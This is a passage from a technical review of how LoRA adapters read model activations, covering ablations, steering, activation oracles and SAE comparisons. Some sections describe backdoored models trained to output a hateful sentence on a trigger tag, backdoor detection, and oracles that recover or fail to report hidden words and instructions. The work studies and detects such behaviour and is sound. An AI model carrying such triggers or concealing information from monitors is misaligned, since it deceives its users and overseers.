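The SAE can find clear features even when each reading responds to several things. If one reading is high for algebra and code, and another is high for algebra and poetry, only algebra makes both high. The 62% therefore describes combinations of readings, often from different layers, and no single row of the adapter has to respond to algebra alone.

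The grades also don't show whether the readings are new. A clear response to "Wait" could come from a direction that the base model's matrices already read strongly or from one they barely read, and the passages would look the same.

### Correlation and cause

A reading that tracks a concept may have little effect on the model's behaviour. When a reading peaks on "Wait", the model has already written the word, so the peak can't have caused it. The peak could influence the words that follow, but only if the adapter's writing direction is strong enough and later components respond to it.

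Ward, Riechers and Shai therefore switched parts of the adapter off and measured how far the model's predicted probabilities moved. Layers 44, 45, 46 and 62 had the largest effects. MLP parts mattered more than attention parts, and those on gate matrices mattered most on average. The adapted model still beat the base model with all the attention parts off, but with all the MLP parts off it did badly on all three tests and fell below the base model on one.

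Attention adapters may still be useful on their own, despite that last result. The ones tested were trained to work alongside the MLP parts, so their changes may not work once those parts are removed. The importance of gate matrices is still relevant here, because they are among the positions where an adapter can read a direction that the base model ignores.

*From LoRA to Language* (2026) also found that most of an adapter's effect came from its MLP part. The adapter was for ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. Over 60 games, the full adapter scored 0.90 both for winning and for following a particular rule. The MLP part alone scored 0.92 on both, while the attention part alone scored 0.77 for winning and 0.07 for following the rule.

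The same work gives a reason to distrust hand-picked examples. It translated the main writing directions of several adapters into words, and for every adapter, most of the game's command words ranked first for some combination of layer, direction and sign. With that many directions to search, a relevant word will turn up somewhere. The same caution applies to the "Wait" and molecule readings, which were also hand-picked.

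Ward, Riechers and Shai tried a more direct test, steering the model with the adapter's directions, but they call the results inconclusive. Steering had visible effects only at more than 50 times the normal strength, where the model tended to backtrack, writing "Wait" and similar words. Backtracking may be a general response to disturbed activations rather than specific to these directions, since random noise also made "Wait" more common in a different reasoning model.

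Masiak and colleagues' experiments provide better causal evidence. Their variant of LoRA, TopKLoRA, sets negative readings to zero and keeps only the k largest at each token. This also prevents M from mixing the rows, so individual readings are meaningful at higher ranks. They trained models to follow instructions normally unless the prompt began with a trigger tag, in which case the model repeated a hateful sentence. They then searched for a set of pairs that passed two tests:

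- **Necessity.** Switching off the set removes the behaviour on every test prompt.
- **Sufficiency.** Switching off the rest of the adapter leaves the behaviour intact, within sampling error.

In gemma-2-2b with adapters on all layers, the smallest set found typically contained 3.4% of the pairs. Switching off a random set of the same size left the backdoor working. Ordinary LoRA of the same rank needed 41.2% of its pairs, though some of that difference may be an artefact, since M can spread a single mechanism over many rows.

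A set of pairs that passes both tests may not be the only one that could produce the behaviour. Masiak and colleagues also trained 11 models in which only certain known pairs could learn the backdoor. Keeping only the full set of those pairs reproduced the backdoor in just two models, but smaller subsets reproduced it in all 11. Apparently, some of the pairs suppressed the behaviour once the rest of the adapter was off. The tests also switch off a pair's reading and writing together, so they can show that the pair matters but not what it reads.

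### A base-model direction put to new use

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether fine-tuning uses something the base model already represented by looking for it in the base model. The paper studies backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model made from Llama-3.1-8B by full fine-tuning rather than LoRA.

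They ran both models on the same reasoning texts and took activations from layer 10, about 8 to 13 tokens before the text backtracked. Subtracting the average activation over the texts gave one direction for each model. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, compared with a typical value of about 0.016 for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Some similarity is expected because the models are closely related and read identical text.

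In steering experiments, adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack about as much as adding the reasoning model's own direction. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. Adding the average activation, or directions taken from other kinds of reasoning step, had much less effect on the reasoning model. The base model's direction didn't directly raise the probability of "wait" or "but", so it seems to represent something more abstract than those words.

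Ward, Lin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed an existing representation. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether the fine-tuned model has a new reader. Components after layer 10 may have already responded to the direction, and training changed what happened next, which would be rerouting. Or they may have barely responded until training changed their weights, which would make them new readers of existing information. Measuring how strongly later matrices respond to the direction before and after fine-tuning would help distinguish these possibilities.

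This direction could induce backtracking but was poor at detecting it, the opposite of the "Wait" reading. It was present in much of the text, including some where the model did not backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. Ward, Lin and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that act together. A search for readings that track a behaviour would probably have missed this direction.

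*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) emphasises what changes. It models a chain of reasoning as a series of switches between hidden states, and finds more distinct states and transitions in reasoning models than in their base models, at sizes from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It describes this as a global reorganisation. The two accounts are compatible, since a model could move between states in a new pattern while using directions it already had. Transplanting the reasoning models' dynamics into base models also improved the base models' performance on hard problems, which suggests that they could already use much of what the transplant supplied.

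### Adapters with a known trigger

An interpretation is easier to check when the experimenter knows what the adapter should read. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained 48 rank-1 adapters to produce a set of words after a trigger. The trigger was a topic word such as "Norway" or "violin" for 32 adapters and a three-digit code such as 864 for the other 16.

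They also trained a language model to take any direction and write text that makes the frozen base model's activations point that way. When the model was given an adapter's reading direction, its text named the trigger in 69% of samples for topics, counting whichever sign of the direction worked better, and in none for codes. Searching ordinary web text for the best-matching passages gave 49% for topics and 5% for codes.

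The topic result is good evidence that those adapters read something the base model already represented, because text about Norway moves the unmodified model's activations towards the adapter's reading direction. The code adapters produced their words on 95.3% of new prompts with the right code and on only 0.1% with other codes. Each adapter reads activations that frozen layers produced, so those activations must also have already distinguished 864 from other numbers.

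A direction can separate two inputs without resembling either. Suppose the activation for 864 is (10, 1) and the activation for every other code is (10, 0). The reading direction (0, 1) gives 1 for the right code and 0 for the rest. Yet its cosine similarity with the activation for 864 is only about 0.10, so a search for text whose activations point along (0, 1) could easily miss 864. If the base model's matrices barely responded to such a direction, the adapter would be a new reader of information that was already in the activations.

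Recording A's output on text can still reveal triggers like this when interpreting the direction fails, provided the text contains the trigger. *LoRAScan* (2026), which examined 75 adapters, detects backdoor prompts from brief spikes in A's output. The spikes are clearest in a small subset of the adapted matrices, where A's output varies little on ordinary prompts.

### Angles that look new

The main evidence against reuse comes from *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026). Prasanth K trained adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 on the attention matrices of Gemma-2-9B, then subtracted the base model's activations from the adapted model's at six layers. Prasanth K trained a separate SAE on these differences for each rank and layer, and compared the SAEs' features with those of an existing SAE for the base model.

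One comparison used principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to larger subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to those already chosen. The angles between the subspaces spanned by each SAE's 256 main directions averaged 73.7 degrees, with little variation by rank, and none were below 20 degrees. Prasanth K takes this as evidence that the adapters' features lie largely outside the base model's.

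However, random subspaces in a high-dimensional space are also far apart. Aubrun (2021), in *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections*, derived how the angles are distributed when the dimensions are large. For two random subspaces that each fill a fraction α of the space, with α at most a half, the angles range from

arccos √(4α(1 − α))

up to 90 degrees. Here α is 256/3,584, or 1/14, so nearly all the angles should lie between 59 and 90 degrees.

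Prasanth K also matched each adapter feature with the most similar base feature and found an average cosine of about 0.071. The paper compares this with zero, which is the average for a single random pair, but each match is the best of 16,384. In 3,584 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.017, and the best of 16,384 is usually about 3.9 standard deviations above zero, or about 0.066. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) study such extremes in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*.

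| Measure | Adapter and base features | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Average principal angle | 73.7° | 76.6° |
| Principal angles above 70° | 66% | 75% |
| Typical (median) best-match cosine | 0.066–0.067 | 0.066 |

The subspaces are therefore slightly closer together than random ones. The typical feature matches the base SAE no better than a random direction does, so it may be new, or it may have hardly moved from its random start during SAE training. About 0.2% to 0.6% of features (40 to 100 per SAE) had a cosine above 0.3 with some base feature, while chance would produce essentially none. These few features could be important, since only about 10 to 42 features were active on a typical token.

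A better baseline would be the similarity between two SAEs trained separately on the base model. Prasanth K acknowledges that this baseline is missing and that the adapted models gave the same outputs as the base model on test prompts. So even a truly new feature in these adapters might have had no effect on behaviour.

### What a failed reconstruction means

Prasanth K also found that the base model's SAE couldn't reconstruct the differences. Its error was 1.13 to 2.46 times the size of the difference, which is worse than always outputting zero, which would give an error of 1. The SAEs trained on the differences had errors of 0.34 to 0.65.

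This could happen without any new features. Suppose an existing feature has strength 5 in the base model and 3 in the adapted model. The difference is −2 times that feature, but an SAE can only add features in positive amounts, so it can't represent the change. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) found this problem in steering vectors, which also come from subtracting activations (*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*). In their main example, about half of the relevant features were stronger in the activations they subtracted.

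Mayne and colleagues found a second problem in the constants built into an SAE. These constants offset components that nearly every activation contains, but subtracting activations to make a steering vector removes those components, so the constants have nothing to offset. When they gave an SAE a steering vector, its strongest feature had a value of 95, and the same feature still had a value of 89 when they gave it a vector of zeros.

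Prasanth K's errors fit this explanation. The error was worst at layer 5, where the differences were smallest, with an average length of about 20. It was much lower at layer 38, where the differences were over 300 long and fixed constants would matter less. Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the two activations separately and then subtracting the feature strengths, which would avoid both problems. Until someone does that for these adapters, the failed reconstruction is weak evidence of new features.

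Higher-rank adapters activated more features in the last layer tested, about 42 per token at rank 32 compared with 30 at rank 4. But at layer 18, rank 8 activated fewer than rank 4. These features describe changes in the activations, so a higher count doesn't mean that A reads more kinds of input.

### Effects that pass through frozen blocks

Prasanth K treats the difference in activations as the adapter's own output, BAx, but by layer 38 the difference also includes the responses of dozens of frozen MLP blocks to earlier changes. Zuo, Huang and Wang (*Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, 2026) tried to measure how much of an adapter's effect passes through such blocks. They trained rank-8 adapters on the query, key and value matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B, using four datasets of instructions, code and dialogue. They then intervened on the output of one block at a time and recorded how much the probability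 of the model's top prediction changed.

MLP blocks accounted for 58.4% of the total change and attention blocks for 41.6%, although the MLP blocks had no adapters. The MLP share was already 56% to 60% in the model without LoRA. To isolate the adapter's contribution better, Zuo and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they replaced a block's output in the adapted model with its output from a run with the adapters off. The MLP share was then 62% to 64%, about 4 to 6 points above the figure without LoRA.

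Frozen MLP blocks therefore produce a substantial part of the effect, which they can do only by responding to what the attention adapters changed. This is rerouting on the output side, as in the program-tracing adapter of Jin and colleagues. The result doesn't show whether the attention adapters read from new directions.

Within the attention effect, value adapters, which change what attention copies, accounted for about 46%. Query and key adapters, which change which tokens it attends to, accounted for about 27% each. The most important layers depended on the task. Zuo and colleagues listed the top seven of 24 layers for each dataset, and only the first three layers of the model were on every list. A high score does not necessarily mean that the adapters do their most important reading in that layer, because the score covers everything the layer's blocks output, including the base model's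 own contribution.

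## Adapters trained to read vectors inserted into a model

When experimenters train an adapter to report a vector they inserted into a model's activations, they know exactly what the adapter has to read. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) did this in *Steering Awareness* with seven chat models, using rank-32 adapters on every attention and MLP matrix.

To make the vector for a concept, they recorded the activation at the end of a prompt such as "Tell me about violins" and subtracted the average activation for 152 neutral words, such as "table" and "bottle". They added the vector to the last token of a new prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the model. The prompt asked whether the model detected an injected thought. Training used 500 concepts and four kinds of example:

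- 50% had a concept vector for the model to name.
- 25% had a concept vector and a prompt that suggested a different concept.
- 12.5% had a random vector of the same length, which the model had to reject.
- 12.5% had no injection.

They also mixed in an equal number of ordinary instruction examples, then tested the models on 121 new concepts.

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Correct concept named |
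|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

No trained model reported an injection on the clean prompts in this test, but Gemma had false alarm rates of 4% to 6% in a separate comparison of token positions.

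The original models may have detected the vectors despite their low scores before training. Fonseca Rivera and Africa cite work by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, who found signs of detection inside models without this training, but the final layers suppressed them. Training may partly teach a model to report a signal it already has.

The training also cut Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K from 82.8% to 13.0%. Reducing the adapter to 70% of its strength raised accuracy to 66.5% but lowered detection from 95% to 77%.

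### Detecting an injection

Detection in Gemma rose with the strength of the vector, from 0% at strength 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. It also depended on direction, so the adapter doesn't respond to just any large disturbance. Fonseca Rivera and Africa computed vectors for the same concepts in other ways and gave them all the same length. Vectors from logistic regression had a cosine of 0.86 with the training method's vectors, and the model detected them 91% of the time. Vectors from principal component analysis had a cosine of 0.29, and the model detected them only 1% of the time.

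The adapter may need only one reader to detect all the concepts. Fonseca Rivera and Africa averaged the changes that the training concepts caused at Gemma's final layer and called the result the detection direction. Vectors for new concepts already had a cosine of about 0.2 with this direction when they entered at layer 28. That is about 12 times the typical value for random directions in Gemma's 3,584 dimensions, so the vectors evidently share a component. By amplifying that component, the adapter could detect every concept without telling them apart.

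By the final layer, the cosine had risen to about 0.75. A linear map plus a constant, fitted to 140 concepts, predicted the final-layer change for 28 new concepts with a cosine of 0.85, compared with 0.44 for rescaling the injected vector. Adding the predicted change directly at the final layer produced a detection probability of 0.503, compared with 0.502 for a real injection at layer 28 and 0.326 for adding the original concept vector at the final layer.

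A similar map described the model without its adapter about as well (a cosine of 0.79, compared with 0.83), but the change it predicted did not trigger a report in the adapted model. Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that fine-tuning redirected an existing computation. The evidence fits this view but doesn't establish it, because skip connections and frozen blocks carry any injected vector forward, and a linear map might describe the result fairly well in many networks. Comparing how later matrices respond before and after training would help test this view, as it would for the backtracking direction.

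This analysis also explains how the model detects an inserted concept better than how it names one. For the concept "anger", the final-layer change strongly promoted "Yes" and "detect" but suppressed "anger" itself. The model names the concept several tokens later, so attention heads presumably have to retrieve it from the prompt, though how they do so is still unclear.

### Naming concepts absent from training

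Gemma correctly named the concept in 78.2% of tests, although none of the 121 concepts had appeared in its training set. No training example linked these concepts' vectors to their names, so training can't have built a reader specifically for any of them. The adapter probably links inserted vectors to concept representations that the model already had. This is an inference from the generalisation, since the experiment didn't trace how the model produced the names.

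The rank limit adds little to this argument. The adapter can take only 32 readings at each matrix, but Gemma has 13 layers after the injection, each with five matrices that read the residual stream. That allows 2,080 readings in total, more than enough for one per concept.

The adapter could instead have learned new readers that are general enough to handle new concepts. Suppose it learned one reader for music and another for wooden objects. A violin vector might activate both, and together they might be enough to produce the word "violin". The result would still depend on the model's existing knowledge of violins, but the reading directions would be new.

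One control would be to assign each concept a random direction and train the adapter to name the concept from that direction. The model wouldn't already connect the two, so success would show that the adapter can learn the connection. If the adapter needed far fewer examples or a much lower rank to name real concept vectors, that would suggest it normally benefits from existing representations. However, this control can't test generalisation, because the directions are chosen independently and learning what one means doesn't help identify another.

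Rotating every concept vector by the same random rotation would solve this problem. Rotation preserves the angles between vectors but points them away from the directions that existing components respond to. For example, rotating (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) by 90 degrees gives (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), and both pairs have a dot product of 0.6. If an adapter trained on rotated vectors could name rotated vectors for concepts it hadn't been trained on, it would have learned a general way to read an unfamiliar set of directions. If it could name only the training concepts, the original result probably depended on existing readers.

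The random vectors in *Steering Awareness* don't serve as this control, because the model learned to reject them rather than to give them meanings.

### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained adapters to answer a much wider range of questions. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its prompt. In the open-weight versions, the oracle is a copy of the target model with a rank-64 adapter on every linear layer.

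A researcher runs the target model on some text, copies its activations from a chosen layer and inserts them into the oracle's residual stream after its second layer. If h is the oracle's activation at a placeholder token and v is the copied activation, the new value is

h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

For example, if h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 2), the inserted part is (0, 5) and the total is (3, 9). The formula keeps the direction of v but discards its length.

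Karvonen and colleagues used about a million training examples. Some 600,000 asked for the text before or after the activations, and the rest asked about system prompts or posed yes-or-no questions about a text. All the activations came from the original target model. The researchers then tested the oracles on fine-tuned versions of it:

- **Secret words.** The model gave hints about a word it had learned not to say. The oracle identified 21% of the words, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.
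- **Hidden instructions.** The oracle recovered 59% of the encoded instructions that another model was following, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used its internals.
- **Invented biographies.** Given activations from a prompt containing only a person's name, the open-weight oracles correctly answered about 14% of questions about that person. Without oracle training, the same models answered about 5%.

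These tests show that an adapter can learn to extract information from activations in unfamiliar situations. They provide weaker evidence about unfamiliar concepts than *Steering Awareness* does, because the secret words include ordinary ones such as "moon" and "gold", which probably appeared often in the oracle's training text.

There is also reason to expect existing readers to help. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) note that activations change direction sharply after the first layer but much less between later layers. An activation from the middle of the target model may therefore already be in a form that the oracle's early layers can partly read.

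### Reading activations and reconstructing text

An oracle can answer correctly by recovering the text that produced the activations and then answering from that text. Researchers call this text inversion. The oracle still has to read the activations, but its answer may contain nothing that a person couldn't see in the transcript.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested an oracle on identical text in different contexts. They gave Qwen3-32B complete maths problems and versions with some information missing, then selected 54 neutral passages that could appear in either solution, such as "That means we only need to". They asked the oracle whether information was missing. It gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases and never correctly identified what was missing. This suggests the oracle relied mainly on the words, but the activations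 at those words may not have contained the missing fact.

They also found that 49.4% of the oracle's answers to questions about reasoning were vague or generic. Others were specific but wrong. On arithmetic problems, the oracle repeatedly suggested 10 and 12, whatever the correct answer was. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that the oracle answers in plain sentences with no indication of certainty, so a user can't easily tell whether an answer was read from the vector or guessed.

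Some results went beyond the immediate text. When Jakkli and colleagues weakly steered a model towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected a change while the model's output still looked normal, though this was a single concept. In another test, the oracle picked the reason for a change in reasoning from four options with 66% accuracy, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the corresponding words. The gap was about three of the test's 15 questions.

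Bauer and colleagues argue that some poor results come from how researchers interpret the oracle's answers. Oracles based on Qwen often say "No" by default. On a test of whether a model's reasoning was sycophantic, the original oracle's answers were only 50% accurate. But the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" still contained a useful signal, ranking a sycophantic example above a non-sycophantic one 83% of the time.

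Better training data also helped. When Bauer and colleagues replaced the question-and-answer set with questions that were hard to answer from the visible text, the oracle's score on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. The score reached 0.435 when they also used more layers, text generated by the target model and a stronger insertion. Repeated sampling can filter out some false answers. On the secret-word task, single answers were 46.6% accurate. Keeping only cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but retained 19.4% of cases.

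### Learning not to report a concept

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that training an oracle on a particular model's activations can make it worse at reading that model.

They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) while giving hints about it. They then trained several oracles from the original Qwen3-8B with the same questions and settings, varying only which model supplied the activations.

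| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact hidden word | Hidden word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| Model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| Model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The scores are for models trained only on the guessing game. The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse requests for the word, which were harder for every oracle to read.

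The blind spot is specific to the word rather than the model. When Bersia and Gaintseva tested the oracles on a model hiding both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on the leaf model gave "moon" a probability of 0.239 and "leaf" only 0.011. The oracle trained on the moon model gave "moon" 0.143 and "leaf" 0.069, and the oracle trained on the original model gave "moon" 0.320 and "leaf" 0.060.

A likely cause is that the hidden word leaves a similar trace in every training activation but rarely belongs in the correct answer, so training rewards the oracle for ignoring the trace. Suppose the hidden word is "leaf" and the frozen weights respond to its trace by raising the word's score by 5. An adapter that lowers the score by 5 would improve the training answers by cancelling that response, without adding a new reader or making new use of an existing one.

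An experiment by Bersia and Gaintseva supports this explanation. When they switched off the adapter in layers 18 to 23 only, the probability of the hidden word rose by a factor of 1.5 to 3 in all five oracles. For "flag" it rose from 0.25 to about 0.73. The information must have reached the oracle, and the remaining weights could use it without further training. But switching off the adapter in the first six layers reduced the probability almost to zero, so the oracle also needs part of the adapter to do the task. That part may help it read the activations, interpret the question or produce the answer in the right format.

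Bersia and Gaintseva also trained classifiers on the oracle's internal activations. The classifiers identified the hidden word over 90% of the time when the target model was giving hints, even for oracles with a blind spot. This is weaker evidence than the intervention, because they averaged the oracle's activations over its answer. If an oracle consistently said "tree" for "leaf" and "ocean" for "wave", a classifier could identify the hidden word from the wrong answers. The classifiers did best at layer 4, although the paper describes inserting the target's activations at layer 18. If so, information about the hidden word could reach layer 4 only through the words the oracle had already generated.

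Similarly, a LessWrong study of oracles trained without a safe base model found that oracles trained from a model that already had a quirk (an unusual behaviour) rarely identified it.

### Reading reconstructed activations

Adapters can also help a model use activations that another system has altered. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the activations at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) reconstruction of them. The reconstruction is imperfect, so it makes the model's predictions worse. They then froze the SAE and the original weights, and trained LoRA adapters to bring the predictions closer to the unaltered model's.

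In Gemma 2 models, the adapters removed 30% to 55% of the extra prediction loss caused by the SAE, and higher ranks consistently removed more. Adapting only the layer after the SAE gave much of the benefit. The method also worked with several SAEs at once, reducing the loss from 7.83 to 2.78 with seven SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B.

Part of this improvement could come from adjusting existing readers. If the SAE reduces a feature's strength from 5 to 4, a later matrix can compensate by reading it 25% more strongly. If the SAE removes the feature completely, no later adapter can read it, although an adapter may be able to estimate its value from related features.

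Adapting the SAE instead of the language model can also fix much of the error. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) found that rank-2 LoRA on the SAE's weights achieved more than half the gain of fine-tuning the whole SAE. This suggests that much of the error is a simple distortion, which would reduce the need for new readers.

### Reading the model's own output again

Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to reuse its own activations by running the middle 12 of its 24 layers repeatedly and feeding their output back in as input. The model had to follow a chain such as "Ben passes to Max, Max passes to Eve", advancing one step each time through those layers.

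One version used rank-16 LoRA on the repeated layers, and the other trained those layers in full. Both also trained a bridge that combined the returned activations with the output of the first six layers. The LoRA version had 6.0 million trainable parameters and the full version had 180.6 million.

| Chain length | Rank-16 LoRA and bridge | Full training and bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 steps (in training) | 99.7% | 98.1% |
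| 9–11 steps | 89.6% | 84.9% |
| 12–14 steps | 35.4% | 45.6% |
| All lengths | 83.8% | 84.0% |

A small adapter can therefore teach a model a procedure that extends to longer chains than those in its training data, at least with the help of the bridge. The bridge contains two full 896 by 896 matrices with no rank limit, which the model could use to read the returned activations in new ways, even if the LoRA pairs only adjusted what happened next. Shapiro didn't compare ranks and trained the adapter with only one random seed, so the lower accuracy on the longest chains may not be due to rank.

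The procedure seems to build on a skill the model already had. Each step requires finding a name on the left of a line and copying the name on the right, which suits the attention patterns of pretrained models. When Shapiro trained the full version to search in the opposite direction, it stalled on longer chains. When he rewrote the table so that the reversed task again went from left to right, the model got 63 of 64 problems right. The model apparently learned to repeat a familiar kind of lookup more easily than it learned a new kind.

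Further training damaged the procedure the adapter had learned, even though the pretrained weights were frozen. Shapiro continued training the adapter on the rewritten reversed task, with 25% to 33% of the examples still drawn from the original task. After 100 steps, accuracy on the original task had fallen to 9% in the worst-affected group of problems, and the model had solved only 2 of 64 reversed problems.
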